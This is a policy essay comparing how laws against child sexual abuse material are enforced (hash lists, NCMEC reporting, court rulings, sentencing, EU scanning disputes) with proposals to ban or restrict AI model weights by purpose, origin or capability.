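# How enforcement against child sexual abuse material differs from policing AI model weights

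## What is being compared, and why do people compare it?

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) consists of images or videos showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Some legal definitions also include realistic computer-generated pictures in which no real child appears. Most countries outlaw CSAM. England and Wales, for example, punishes people for making, sharing or possessing it. Some officials, researchers and commentators now want to keep certain AI models out of circulation too. A released model is also a file that anyone can copy, so CSAM law is an obvious template for them. How well it fits depends on what sort of file a model is and which models a ban would cover.

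### The files, and how to recognise them

An AI model's weights are a very long list of numbers that hold what it learned in training. They are stored in files that a computer can copy and run. *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on open models from the Centre for Future Generations, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. When someone types "red bicycle" into an image generator, its weights determine the picture that comes out. A model is open-weight when its developer lets anyone download those files. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model. A business can run and alter it on its own servers, where Moonshot can't monitor it.

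Anyone who holds the weights can change them. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose, as when a law firm trains a general chatbot on its own contracts. An adapter does a similar job with a small add-on file, leaving the large model's own files unchanged. A popular kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), might make an image generator draw in the style of one cartoonist. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that a few images and consumer hardware are enough to train a LoRA. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires no access to the stronger model's weights. For example, a start-up might put a million questions to a leading chatbot and train its own model on the answers.

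Companies that look for known CSAM on their services rely on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a program recognise the file again without anyone having to view it. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, so trimming one row of pixels from a photograph produces an entirely different code. A perceptual hash encodes how an image looks, so the trimmed photograph still matches. Many companies check files against shared lists of hashes of known prohibited files. Some platforms already block uploads of models that appear on lists of known CSAM generators, according to Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, but cryptographic hashing misses any model that has been altered even slightly.

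### A file forbidden in itself

People who want to ban an AI model are drawn to CSAM law because it is the best-known law that treats a digital file as forbidden in itself. The legality of most files depends on the circumstances. A copy of a film, for example, can be lawful or infringing depending on who gave permission. But no one's permission can make it lawful for a member of the public to keep CSAM. Kale and colleagues, writing mainly about the United States, list reporting hotlines and police as the bodies that may hold it. With narrow exceptions, AI developers may not, even to test their own safeguards.

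The rule is less clear for synthetic images. US law protects a wholly synthetic image that shows no identifiable child unless the image is obscene. Obscenity depends on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or other value, which Mai and colleagues call a contextual judgment. The law also forbids some information other than CSAM. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, point to UK counter-terrorism law, which covers information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone preparing an attack. But that offence is much less familiar to the public, and it has no comparable system of hotlines and shared hash lists for legislators to copy.

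The precedent also answers the most common objection to banning open-weight models, that the ban would come too late. An analysis in Just Security predicts that a rush to ban Chinese models would fail because nobody can recall weights once someone has downloaded them. Nobody can recall a downloaded photograph either, but governments still ban CSAM. The comparison shows that leakage alone is no reason to forgo a ban, but it leaves open how much a ban on weights would achieve and how much it would burden people who use them lawfully.

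### Who makes the comparison

Few writers have made the comparison in print, and hardly anyone has argued it in detail for general-purpose models. The clearest example is *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants mandatory safety reviews for both open and closed models, and a ban on those that fail. He quotes an opposing argument from the reporter Tony Peng that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy responds mainly by drawing a comparison with gun control. He mentions CSAM in one clause, alongside copyright infringement, as an example of conduct that governments outlaw even though "bad actors" continue it.

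Pairing CSAM with copyright infringement does little to help MacCarthy's case, because ordinary people infringe copyright casually, so the two examples point to very different results from a ban. He is more persuasive about how a ban would work. Someone who wants a banned model must usually download it from a platform such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. A ban would push the model underground, and most companies would not use it there. For foreign facilities that US law cannot reach, MacCarthy looks to cooperation with China, citing as a precedent the two countries' joint police work against CSAM networks. He nonetheless calls banning models simply because they are open "a terrible idea".

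Most of the imagery in this debate comes from guns. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay of August 2026, gives the slogan of the models' defenders as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The essay mentions child pornography as a crime that people might commit with open weights, but draws no lessons from how the law deals with it. Its author also tried to find out who was leading the campaign for a ban, but nobody would admit to it. Lawfare reports a claim, from one unnamed source close to the Trump administration, that leading AI laboratories or their allies were lobbying for a ban. Anthropic was an obvious suspect because it had not signed an industry letter in favour of open weights, but it has not called for a ban, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. It has asked for compulsory safety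 testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

People who study abuse imagery make a more exact comparison, which covers far fewer models. They ask whether some weights might already be CSAM legally. UK law treats data "capable of conversion" into an indecent image as equivalent to the image, and US Justice Department guidance is similar, so that nobody can escape a possession charge by compressing a file. Gorwa and Veale reason that if a model has memorised an illegal picture and reproduces it on a simple request, hosting the model amounts to hosting the picture. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, goes further and argues that legislators should treat weights trained on CSAM as potential reproductions of it. He thought that US statutes did not then cover such weights, because a list of numbers is probably not a "visual depiction", and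 he urged Congress to make it a crime to create, possess or distribute models trained primarily to produce CSAM. He also foresaw a gap, since someone could distil a new model from the first model's outputs, and its weights would then derive only from synthetic pictures.

Mai and colleagues are more doubtful about conversion. A zip file corresponds one-to-one to the picture inside it, whereas weights encode a function learned from many pictures. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract 350,000 of the most-duplicated training images from an image generator and recovered 109 near copies, about three in every ten thousand. This is strong evidence against treating a general image generator as a container of its training data. It is weaker evidence against Gupta, who is concerned with models fine-tuned on a small illegal collection, because models fine-tuned on small collections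 tend to reveal more of their training data. Researchers have not yet systematically measured how much imagery can be recovered from adapters.

Gorwa and Veale also give the main reason to be cautious about the comparison, which is that a model is a tool as well as a store of content. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked a chatbot that its maker had trained on posts from a hate forum, and one user objected that "a model is a tool". The user had a point, because the same weights could be used for a harassment campaign or for research into detecting toxic speech. Engineers and lawyers call such things dual-use, meaning they have both valuable lawful uses and harmful ones. Rules against abuse images don't require anyone to weigh valuable uses against harmful ones.

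### Purpose, origin and capability bans

People who talk about banning AI models may mean any of three bans. A purpose ban covers models made or adapted for a criminal purpose. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, for example, makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, though the offence is not yet in force. An origin ban covers models from a named country or company. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended a limited one that would keep Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A capability ban covers models whose abilities or training scale exceed a threshold considered dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that sets the threshold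 at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training.

People arguing for restriction can easily shift from one of these to another. *Policy Approaches*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), reports that supporters of restricting weights say it could make biological weapons harder to obtain and stop "countries of concern" from building on American models. These are separate worries, about what a model can do and who gets to use it.

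The bans would also cover different models. Training an adapter at home on a few dozen images takes far less than the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, even if the adapter's purpose is criminal. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that anyone can download, has no criminal purpose, but it took about 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train, according to the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox*. A new training run of that size would be 38 times the treaty's limit. A ban on Chinese models would cover Kimi K3 even if every test found it harmless.

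Each ban requires the authorities to establish a different fact. For a purpose ban, they must show what somebody made the model for. For a capability ban, they must show what it can do, or at least how much computing went into it. For an origin ban, they must show where it came from, which becomes harder to settle once people modify the files. The Atlantic Council asks how a US ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, to a Chinese model that a US start-up has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. CSAM law doesn't raise these questions, because a picture's origin doesn't affect whether it is illegal.

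### How far enforcement can go

Bans vary in breadth and, separately, in enforcement intensity, meaning how far the state goes to make them effective. The mildest measure is a procurement rule, under which a government declines to buy certain models or let its contractors use them. The House chairs' recommendation is mostly a measure of this kind, and a private company with no government work could ignore it.

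Some companies also remove or block models voluntarily. Thorn (2025), an American child-protection organisation, published progress reports from companies that had pledged to prevent AI-generated CSAM. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it had removed 183 models optimised for producing such material. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, said it used Thorn's hash list to block problematic models. Thorn did not check the figures, and the reports cover only companies that made the pledge.

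Some laws require hosts to act. In the United States, a platform that becomes aware of CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, it also has 48 hours to act on a valid request to remove sexual images of an identifiable person. Regulators are beginning to consider model libraries in a similar way. MLex reports that the European Commission is examining findings that Hugging Face may be giving people access to tools that can generate CSAM, and that the Commission has pointed to its powers under the Digital Services Act.

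Possession offences move the burden from the platform to the individual. Mai and colleagues record that Tennessee has made it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed for creating CSAM. Compulsory scanning goes further, requiring companies to examine what people store or send whether or not anybody has complained. For models, this could mean screening every uploaded adapter. Researchers have methods that can flag a suspect adapter without producing an illegal picture, and hosts could adopt them voluntarily. Requiring hosts to use them would be a much heavier measure, because every uploader would be subject to inspection. Inspecting hardware goes furthest, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips.

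A broader law is not necessarily a stricter one. Tennessee's offence is narrow but severe, while the House proposal covers every open-weight model from China but places few demands on most users. Someone can therefore support prison for possessing a CSAM generator and oppose any penalty for downloading Kimi K3.

Whether CSAM law is a good guide to enforcing a ban on weights depends on five differences. Hardly anyone defends CSAM, whereas Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies have signed a public letter in favour of open-weight AI. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, while the public has none for CSAM. People who seek out abuse images are offenders with every reason to hide, but the users of Chinese models include American start-ups and large firms that have no such reason. A photograph is easy to send between phones, while the weights of a leading model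 fill many large files. Finally, a perceptual hash can find a photograph after somebody has cropped or resaved it, because it still looks like the same photograph, but nobody yet has an equally dependable way to recognise a model after further training.

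## How is the ban on CSAM enforced, and how much does it achieve?

Much of the world's enforcement against CSAM begins in the United States, because American companies have users in almost every country and must report the CSAM they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes the reports to the police. Suppose a man uses an American cloud-storage service to store a photograph that police first seized years ago. The case has to pass through the company, NCMEC and at least one police force before a court can sentence him, and it can stall at any of these stages.

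### The company may search

The storage company checks the photograph against hash lists, including one from NCMEC. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC's analysts look at a picture at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

Federal law doesn't require the company to make this comparison. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, the statute behind the reporting system, does not make companies "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for CSAM, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) points out. The reason is the Fourth Amendment, which generally forbids the government to search people's private files without a warrant. It binds a private company only if the company is searching on the government's behalf rather than on its own initiative. Courts usually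 throw out evidence from an unlawful search, so requiring companies to scan could cause the resulting prosecutions to fail. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues call such a requirement unconstitutional and self-defeating.

Defendants have argued that the system already compels companies to search for CSAM. One man said that AOL had acted as a government agent when it scanned his email, since the law made it report any CSAM it detected. A federal appeals court disagreed, because a company that must report CSAM can still choose not to search for it.

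Companies use this freedom differently. In 2023 Facebook sent 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267, although many Apple products also store files that users have made or uploaded.

If an American ban on weights forced cloud companies to search customers' private storage for banned models, defendants could object to the evidence in the same way. Public model libraries would be much easier to police, since anyone can already see what they host.

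### The company must report

Once the company knows about the photograph, Section 2258A requires it to report the apparent offence to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998. But the law lets the company decide what to put in the report. A detective has somewhere to start if the company sends the file, the time of the upload and the uploader's internet address, but almost nothing to work with if it reports only that somebody uploaded something illegal.

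The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act) of 2024 requires companies to also report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone approaches a child over the internet for sexual purposes. Companies must keep the contents of their reports for a year.

More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but only a little over 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of all reports. Members of the public sent about 170,000, less than 1% of the total. NCMEC therefore gets most of its information from a few companies that have chosen to search for the material.

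### NCMEC sorts and refers

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. When a new file arrives, an analyst labels it with the type of content and the child's estimated age, and NCMEC's software then recognises the file if anyone reports it again. The man's photograph is old, so the software can recognise it. That leaves analysts more time for new pictures, which may show a child who is still being abused. Analysts labelled 14.6 million files during the year, and NCMEC flagged more than 53,000 reports to police as urgent.

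NCMEC next tries to work out where the uploader is. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and 14% concerned users whose location was unknown. NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories. It classes a report as a "referral" if the company has given police enough information to act on, and as "informational" if the company has given too little information or if the picture has gone viral and companies have reported it many times. American police usually take the "informational" label as permission to ignore the report. NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, which together exceed the number of reports it received, perhaps because some go to more than one country.

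Sometimes NCMEC can't open the photograph. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a government body or agent, so without a warrant it may look only at what the company has already looked at. If an employee of the storage company viewed the photograph, NCMEC and the police may view it too. If only software matched it, courts disagree about whether they need a warrant. Three federal appeals courts have accepted a hash match as sufficient, partly because somebody must once have viewed an identical file, but a fourth held in 2021 that police need a warrant. As a precaution, NCMEC leaves such files unopened. It also avoids telling companies what to search for, because its instructions might make them government agents too.

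When NCMEC learns that an image is online, it also asks the company hosting it to take it down. Whether the company complies depends on its terms of service. NCMEC keeps sending notices until the company deals with the image, and it publishes a list of notices that did not lead to removal. It sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average. That is quick for an image that may have circulated for years, but it gives people plenty of time to copy it.

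### Police choose which reports to investigate

If the uploader seems to live in the United States, the report will probably go to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children. The task force can investigate, pass the report to local police or close it.

Grossman and her colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, interviewed 66 people in 2023 and 2024 about how well this works. Police had far more reports than they could handle. The researchers concluded that officers also could not tell which reports mattered. Two reports might each describe a man uploading one old image, and nothing in them would show that only one would lead to somebody who was abusing a child. In one case, a report of a single image led to five arrests, including that of a father who was selling his son for abuse.

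Trivial reports made the choice harder. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes an imagined detective who spends 15 minutes closing three reports about the same well-known meme. The meme is illegal because it shows a naked child in a sexual pose, but the people sharing it think it is a joke. The detective then obtains a warrant to open another file and finds the same meme. Real officers disagreed about how common such reports were. One in a local force told the researchers that 90% of what he received was "garbage", while another, in a well-resourced department, thought very few reports were truly useless. They probably disagreed partly because some forces can spare more staff to follow up weak leads.

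A few of these problems have eased since 2024. At that time, companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days, so it was often gone by the time police asked for it. They must now keep it for a year, which should prevent much of that loss.

The quality of reports has also improved, though only after public pressure. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, released NCMEC's complaints about eight companies that had sent 81% of the previous year's reports. Only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr gave any location. Amazon's AI division had sent 1.1 million reports, and police could act on none of them, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. By August NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight had made substantive improvements. Grindr, for instance, had resubmitted about 7,000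 reports with better location data and promised to do the same for another 54,000. Fuller reports should help detectives choose between cases, but detectives still have limited time to investigate them.

The Stanford researchers also expected a surge in AI-generated images to make these problems worse. In 2025, more than 182,000 reports, less than 1% of the total, concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make such images. They have not yet overwhelmed the CyberTipline, but each newly generated image takes up an analyst's time, unlike an old photograph.

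### Arrests and sentences

US law doesn't require police to tell NCMEC what became of a report, so national estimates of arrests are rough. Grossman and colleagues found two national estimates of the share of task-force reports that led to an arrest, 5% and 7.6%. One task-force officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child being blackmailed with sexual images.

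Indiana's task force received 29,635 reports in 2025, 38% more than the year before, and carried out 3,164 investigations, according to Giant FM's *ISP Protect Hoosier Kids From Online Predators*. The radio station WIBC reports nearly 500 arrests and more than 120 children rescued from continuing abuse in a year. That is about one investigation for every nine reports and one arrest for every 60. Neither ratio measures an offender's chance of arrest. Several reports may concern the same offender, which would make the true chance higher, but some arrests probably came from undercover work rather than reports.

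People convicted of CSAM offenses in federal court can expect years in prison. In fiscal year 2025, federal courts sentenced 1,432 people for possessing, receiving or trafficking in CSAM, 18% more than in 2021, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Child Pornography Offenses*. Of these, 99% went to prison, and the average sentence was 118 months, almost ten years. The average was 156 months for trafficking and 83 months for possession.

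The man with the photograph would face no mandatory minimum if a court convicted him only of possession and he had no earlier conviction for sexual abuse or CSAM. People in that position received 65 months on average. These sentences are heavy even though judges went below the range in the official guidelines in more than half of all cases. About three-quarters of those sentenced had little or no criminal record. The figures cover only federal courts and exclude people sentenced for producing CSAM, so they understate how many Americans go to prison for crimes involving it.

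Offenders in the United States face severe punishment if convicted, but most reports about them do not lead to an arrest.

### Operations against closed groups

Hash matching works only where a company is able and willing to search. Many offenders use closed groups instead, and police have to get into those by other means.

Interpol's *95 arrested in operation targeting distribution of child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced that police in 17 countries had arrested 95 people in October 2026 and broken up messaging groups whose members shared abuse material and made money from it. Officers in Ecuador alone seized more than 4,000 files, according to Detaille's *Interpol* (2026), an article for the Luxembourg broadcaster RTL. Three months earlier, Norwegian police had announced 28 arrests across seven countries. The suspects, men aged 22 to 54, had paid in cryptocurrency to enter several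 forums on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations, according to the South China Morning Post's *Norway police says 28 arrested in international child porn operation* (2026).

Other operations start with the images and try to identify the child. In September 2026 Europol, the EU's police agency, brought specialists from 28 countries to The Hague for 12 days to study images and videos for clues. They identified 18 previously unknown victims and five offenders, and determined the whereabouts of 147 victims, according to The Brussels Times' *European police identify 18 child victims of sexual abuse* (2026). Europol's task force has identified 1,260 victims since 2014.

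These numbers are far smaller than the 21.3 million reports, but they count results, namely arrests and rescued children, while a report is only information that may lead to one.

### Why report counts do not measure abuse

NCMEC warns in *Data Insights* that the number of reports doesn't measure how common a crime is or how many children have suffered it. The number also doesn't show how many cases police opened.

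Repetition and mistakes inflate the number of reports. Hundreds of reports may concern the same offender, and about half of the images that companies reported in 2025 were duplicates. When Amazon's staff reviewed the 1.1 million reports from its AI division, 99.6% were false positives and only 4,376 were CSAM, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. These errors make the effect of AI harder to measure, because NCMEC had counted 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI, and nearly three-quarters of them came from Amazon.

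A change in the law can also affect the number of reports. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes this twelvefold rise to the REPORT Act. The rise came from companies reporting cases that many of them had not reported before, not from a twelvefold increase in trafficking.

Counts can also fall for misleading reasons. The CyberTipline received about 40% fewer reports in 2025 than in 2023, when it received 36.2 million. Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google, Microsoft, Discord and X about the "puzzling and alarming" drop in their 2024 reports (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Launches Inquiry with Tech Companies on Efforts to Protect Kids Online*, 2025). A drop like this might mean that people shared less CSAM, that companies searched less or grouped duplicates differently, or that encryption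 hid more from them. We can't tell which from the total alone. If every company stopped searching, reports would fall almost to nothing, but the abuse would continue.

A government that banned certain model weights would have the same trouble interpreting its statistics. A rise in takedowns from model libraries could mean that more people were uploading banned models, or only that the libraries had started looking for them.

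### Suppression without elimination

Nobody knows how much CSAM people would share if there were no searches or prison sentences, so there is no way to measure exactly what enforcement achieves. The case for the system rests on more direct evidence. The Indiana figures suggest that it helps police find children who would otherwise still be suffering abuse, and many of the people whom Grossman and colleagues interviewed called it extremely valuable despite their complaints. The researchers also argue that removing the material does good even without an arrest, because it reduces the harm to the people pictured and makes others less likely to come across it by accident.

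Enforcement has not eliminated the material. NCMEC describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files people and companies send it, an average of about 190 times a day. Each appearance was a small success, since somebody had noticed the file and reported it, but these reports have not stopped the images from circulating.

The situation in Britain looks similar. The Internet Watch Foundation, the UK's reporting hotline, confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025 as showing or leading to CSAM, 7% more than in 2024, though the usual caution about report counts applies. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* cites an estimate that up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children. The authorities have identified only a minority of them. Not all will have committed a crime, but even a small fraction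 would be more than the police could investigate one by one. An American officer told the Stanford researchers that arrests alone would not solve the problem.

Removing most copies of a picture is still worthwhile, because fewer strangers will see it and the person in it suffers again when another stranger looks. The same reasoning supports a ban on a model adapted to produce pictures of a particular child, since that child is better off if fewer people use it. It gives much less support to a ban on a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because one surviving copy in the wrong hands could be enough to cause a disaster.

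## How much of CSAM enforcement depends on moral agreement?

When the CyberTipline receives a report about a man in Manila, American police can't arrest him. Police in the Philippines have to consider what he did a crime worth investigating. Most reports concern people outside the United States, so most of the system's work depends on other countries sharing the American view of the offence.

### What agreement supplies

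Most governments have committed themselves to that view by treaty. The Optional Protocol on the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography, which the UN adopted in 2000, obliges its parties to outlaw the production, distribution and sale of CSAM. It had 178 parties by 30 April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them. A country that hasn't ratified the protocol may still outlaw CSAM. Ireland, for example, signed in 2000 and has not ratified, but it has had its own law against CSAM since 1998.

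National laws took longer to converge. The International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC), a US charity, has compared the laws of 196 countries since 2006. It counts a country's laws as sufficient if they meet at least four of five criteria, such as defining CSAM and banning possession even by people who don't mean to share it. Only 27 countries passed in the first review, according to ICMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The number rose to 118 in 2018 and to 138 in the tenth edition, summarised in ICMEC (2023). Ten countries still had no law specifically addressing CSAM.

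Agreement is strongest about making and selling the material and weaker about possessing it. This matters here because some proposed bans on weights would punish possession. The Optional Protocol covers possession only when the holder intends to do something further, such as distribute or sell the material. Japan ratified the protocol in 2005 but did not outlaw simple possession until 2014. In ICMEC's tenth review, 28 countries with incomplete laws still did not punish simple possession.

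The UN Convention against Cybercrime would close that gap. Its Article 14 requires states to outlaw possessing CSAM on a computer as well as producing and sharing it. But the convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts three, along with 96 signatures. The United States has not signed. The hesitation has little to do with CSAM. Russia first proposed the convention, and technology companies and civil-society groups objected to much of the early text.

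Even Article 14 has opponents. Qatar, the first country to ratify the convention, declared that it would not be bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16 because they conflict with Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Qatar probably finds the articles too lenient, as C-Fam, a socially conservative American advocacy group, certainly does. C-Fam's *The New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens the Door to Child Pornography* attacks the convention for letting states exempt some virtual images and some sexual images that minors make of themselves. These are real disagreements, but both sides think they are protecting children.

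Agreement that CSAM is a crime leads people and organisations to help enforcement without a court order. NCMEC can send reports to police in 170 countries and territories because those police already have a similar crime to investigate. INHOPE's *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (2024) describes a network of 54 hotlines in 50 countries, with more than 200 analysts who work to get the material removed. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo voluntarily scan private messages in Europe. The list is short, but it includes some of the largest companies in the world, and few of their customers would object to CSAM being the target.

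The public also seems to accept long sentences. During Ketanji Brown Jackson's Supreme Court confirmation hearings in 2022, Senator Josh Hawley attacked her for giving CSAM offenders less prison time than the federal guidelines recommended. Her supporters mostly replied, correctly, that other judges did the same. But politicians have more to gain from calling a CSAM sentence lenient than from calling it excessive.

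### Disputes over searching

People who agree that CSAM is a crime still disagree about how far anyone may go to find it. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos on the device against a list of CSAM hashes before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. If an account had more than about 30 matches, Apple's staff would look at the matching photos and report the user to NCMEC.

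Apple designed the plan to reveal less than ordinary scanning, in which a company can examine everything on its servers. Thousands of people still signed a letter against it, fearing that once a phone could compare its owner's photographs with a list, a government would order Apple to add other pictures, such as images from a banned protest. Apple promised to refuse and said it would use only hashes that child-protection groups in at least two countries had supplied. This didn't persuade the critics, because a future law could override the promise. Apple paused the plan after a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

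That decision helps to explain why Apple sends NCMEC so few reports. Apple kept its Communication Safety feature, which warns children on their own devices about nude pictures and doesn't report anyone. In *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, the software developer Michael Tsai (2025) could not tell whether this feature would satisfy the scanning rules that European governments were proposing. A reader replied that it wouldn't, since the feature protects children from nudity and the rules were meant to catch adults sharing CSAM.

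The European dispute has lasted longer. EU privacy law generally stops companies from inspecting private messages, but since 2021 a temporary exemption has let them search for CSAM. In 2022 the European Commission proposed permanent rules that would also let authorities order companies to search messages, even end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. The European Parliament wanted these orders to be a last resort and a judge to approve each one. The Council, which represents national governments, left compulsory orders out of its 2025 position, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

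The temporary exemption expired while the institutions argued. In March 2026 the Parliament backed an extension to August 2027 by 458 votes to 103, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. But it wanted to change what the exemption covered, and the Council did not. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that the talks failed on 16 March. Ten days later the Parliament rejected a longer extension by 311 votes to 228.

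From 3 April, companies therefore had no exemption for scanning Europeans' private messages, even to find photographs that police had identified years before. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU fills legal gap on child-abuse material* (2026) reports that governments restored the exemption in July. It now runs until 3 April 2028. In return, the Council accepted the Parliament's demand to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

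The permanent rules remain unsettled in early December 2026. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that sets out the positions. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search all users' content for known images, new images and adults grooming children. The Parliament would limit searches to known images and particular suspects, and would require prior approval. It would accept compulsory orders on those terms.

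The dispute is also about encryption again. According to Reuter, a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that companies could then scan messages on the phone before encrypting them, much as Apple once planned to scan photographs. Negotiators are due to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thinks it far from certain that they will. If they fail, the temporary exemption continues.

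Supporters and opponents of scanning both care about children, but they disagree about privacy, error and what a later government might do with the same tools. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. O’Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation has told the Irish government that children's safety is at risk unless the EU institutions agree "without delay".

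A plan to search phones or private storage for banned weights would face all of these objections. Some people would also object because they see nothing wrong with the weights themselves, an objection Apple and the EU never had to answer.

### No agreement about weights

The case for a capability ban comes closest to treating weights as CSAM law treats pictures. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty, and MIRI's *Summary* of it says that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, whoever builds it. If that is right, a sufficiently capable model is dangerous in anybody's hands, and a good motive is no excuse for having one. But most of the dispute is about whether that prediction is correct, whereas the case against CSAM doesn't depend on one.

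In January 2025 Senator Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would have banned importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, including open models. The bill borrowed its penalties from export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison, the same federal maximum as for a first offence of distributing CSAM. Critics pointed out that "import" might cover downloading a Chinese model at home. Congress has not passed the bill, and American companies have since adopted Chinese models widely.

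Two weeks before Hawley introduced it, the outgoing Biden administration had taken a much milder approach. Its Framework for AI Diffusion put model weights under US export control for the first time, requiring companies to get a licence to send the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule exempted published weights because the Commerce Department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* also attributes the exemption partly to the backlash against SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that covered open models and that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

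In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind even this narrow rule, which the previous administration had issued. It said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with friendly countries. The US can't easily ask other countries to treat possession of model weights as a serious crime when its own policy on them changed within four months. By contrast, US presidents of both parties have left the ban on CSAM in place.

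In July 2026, after a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of the most advanced models if it judged them unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power would apply before release, while a model is still on its developer's servers, and it is unclear what the bill would do about weights already in circulation.

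Also in September, Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Hawley and the bill's supporters both want to counter Chinese models, but Hawley would keep them out by law, while this bill would try to persuade their users to switch to American ones, an approach no bill has ever taken to foreign CSAM.

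China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, has encouraged open release. The AI plan its State Council issued in August 2025 called for supporting open-source communities. The Chinese government also censors the output of public chatbots, so it doesn't oppose controlling AI in general.

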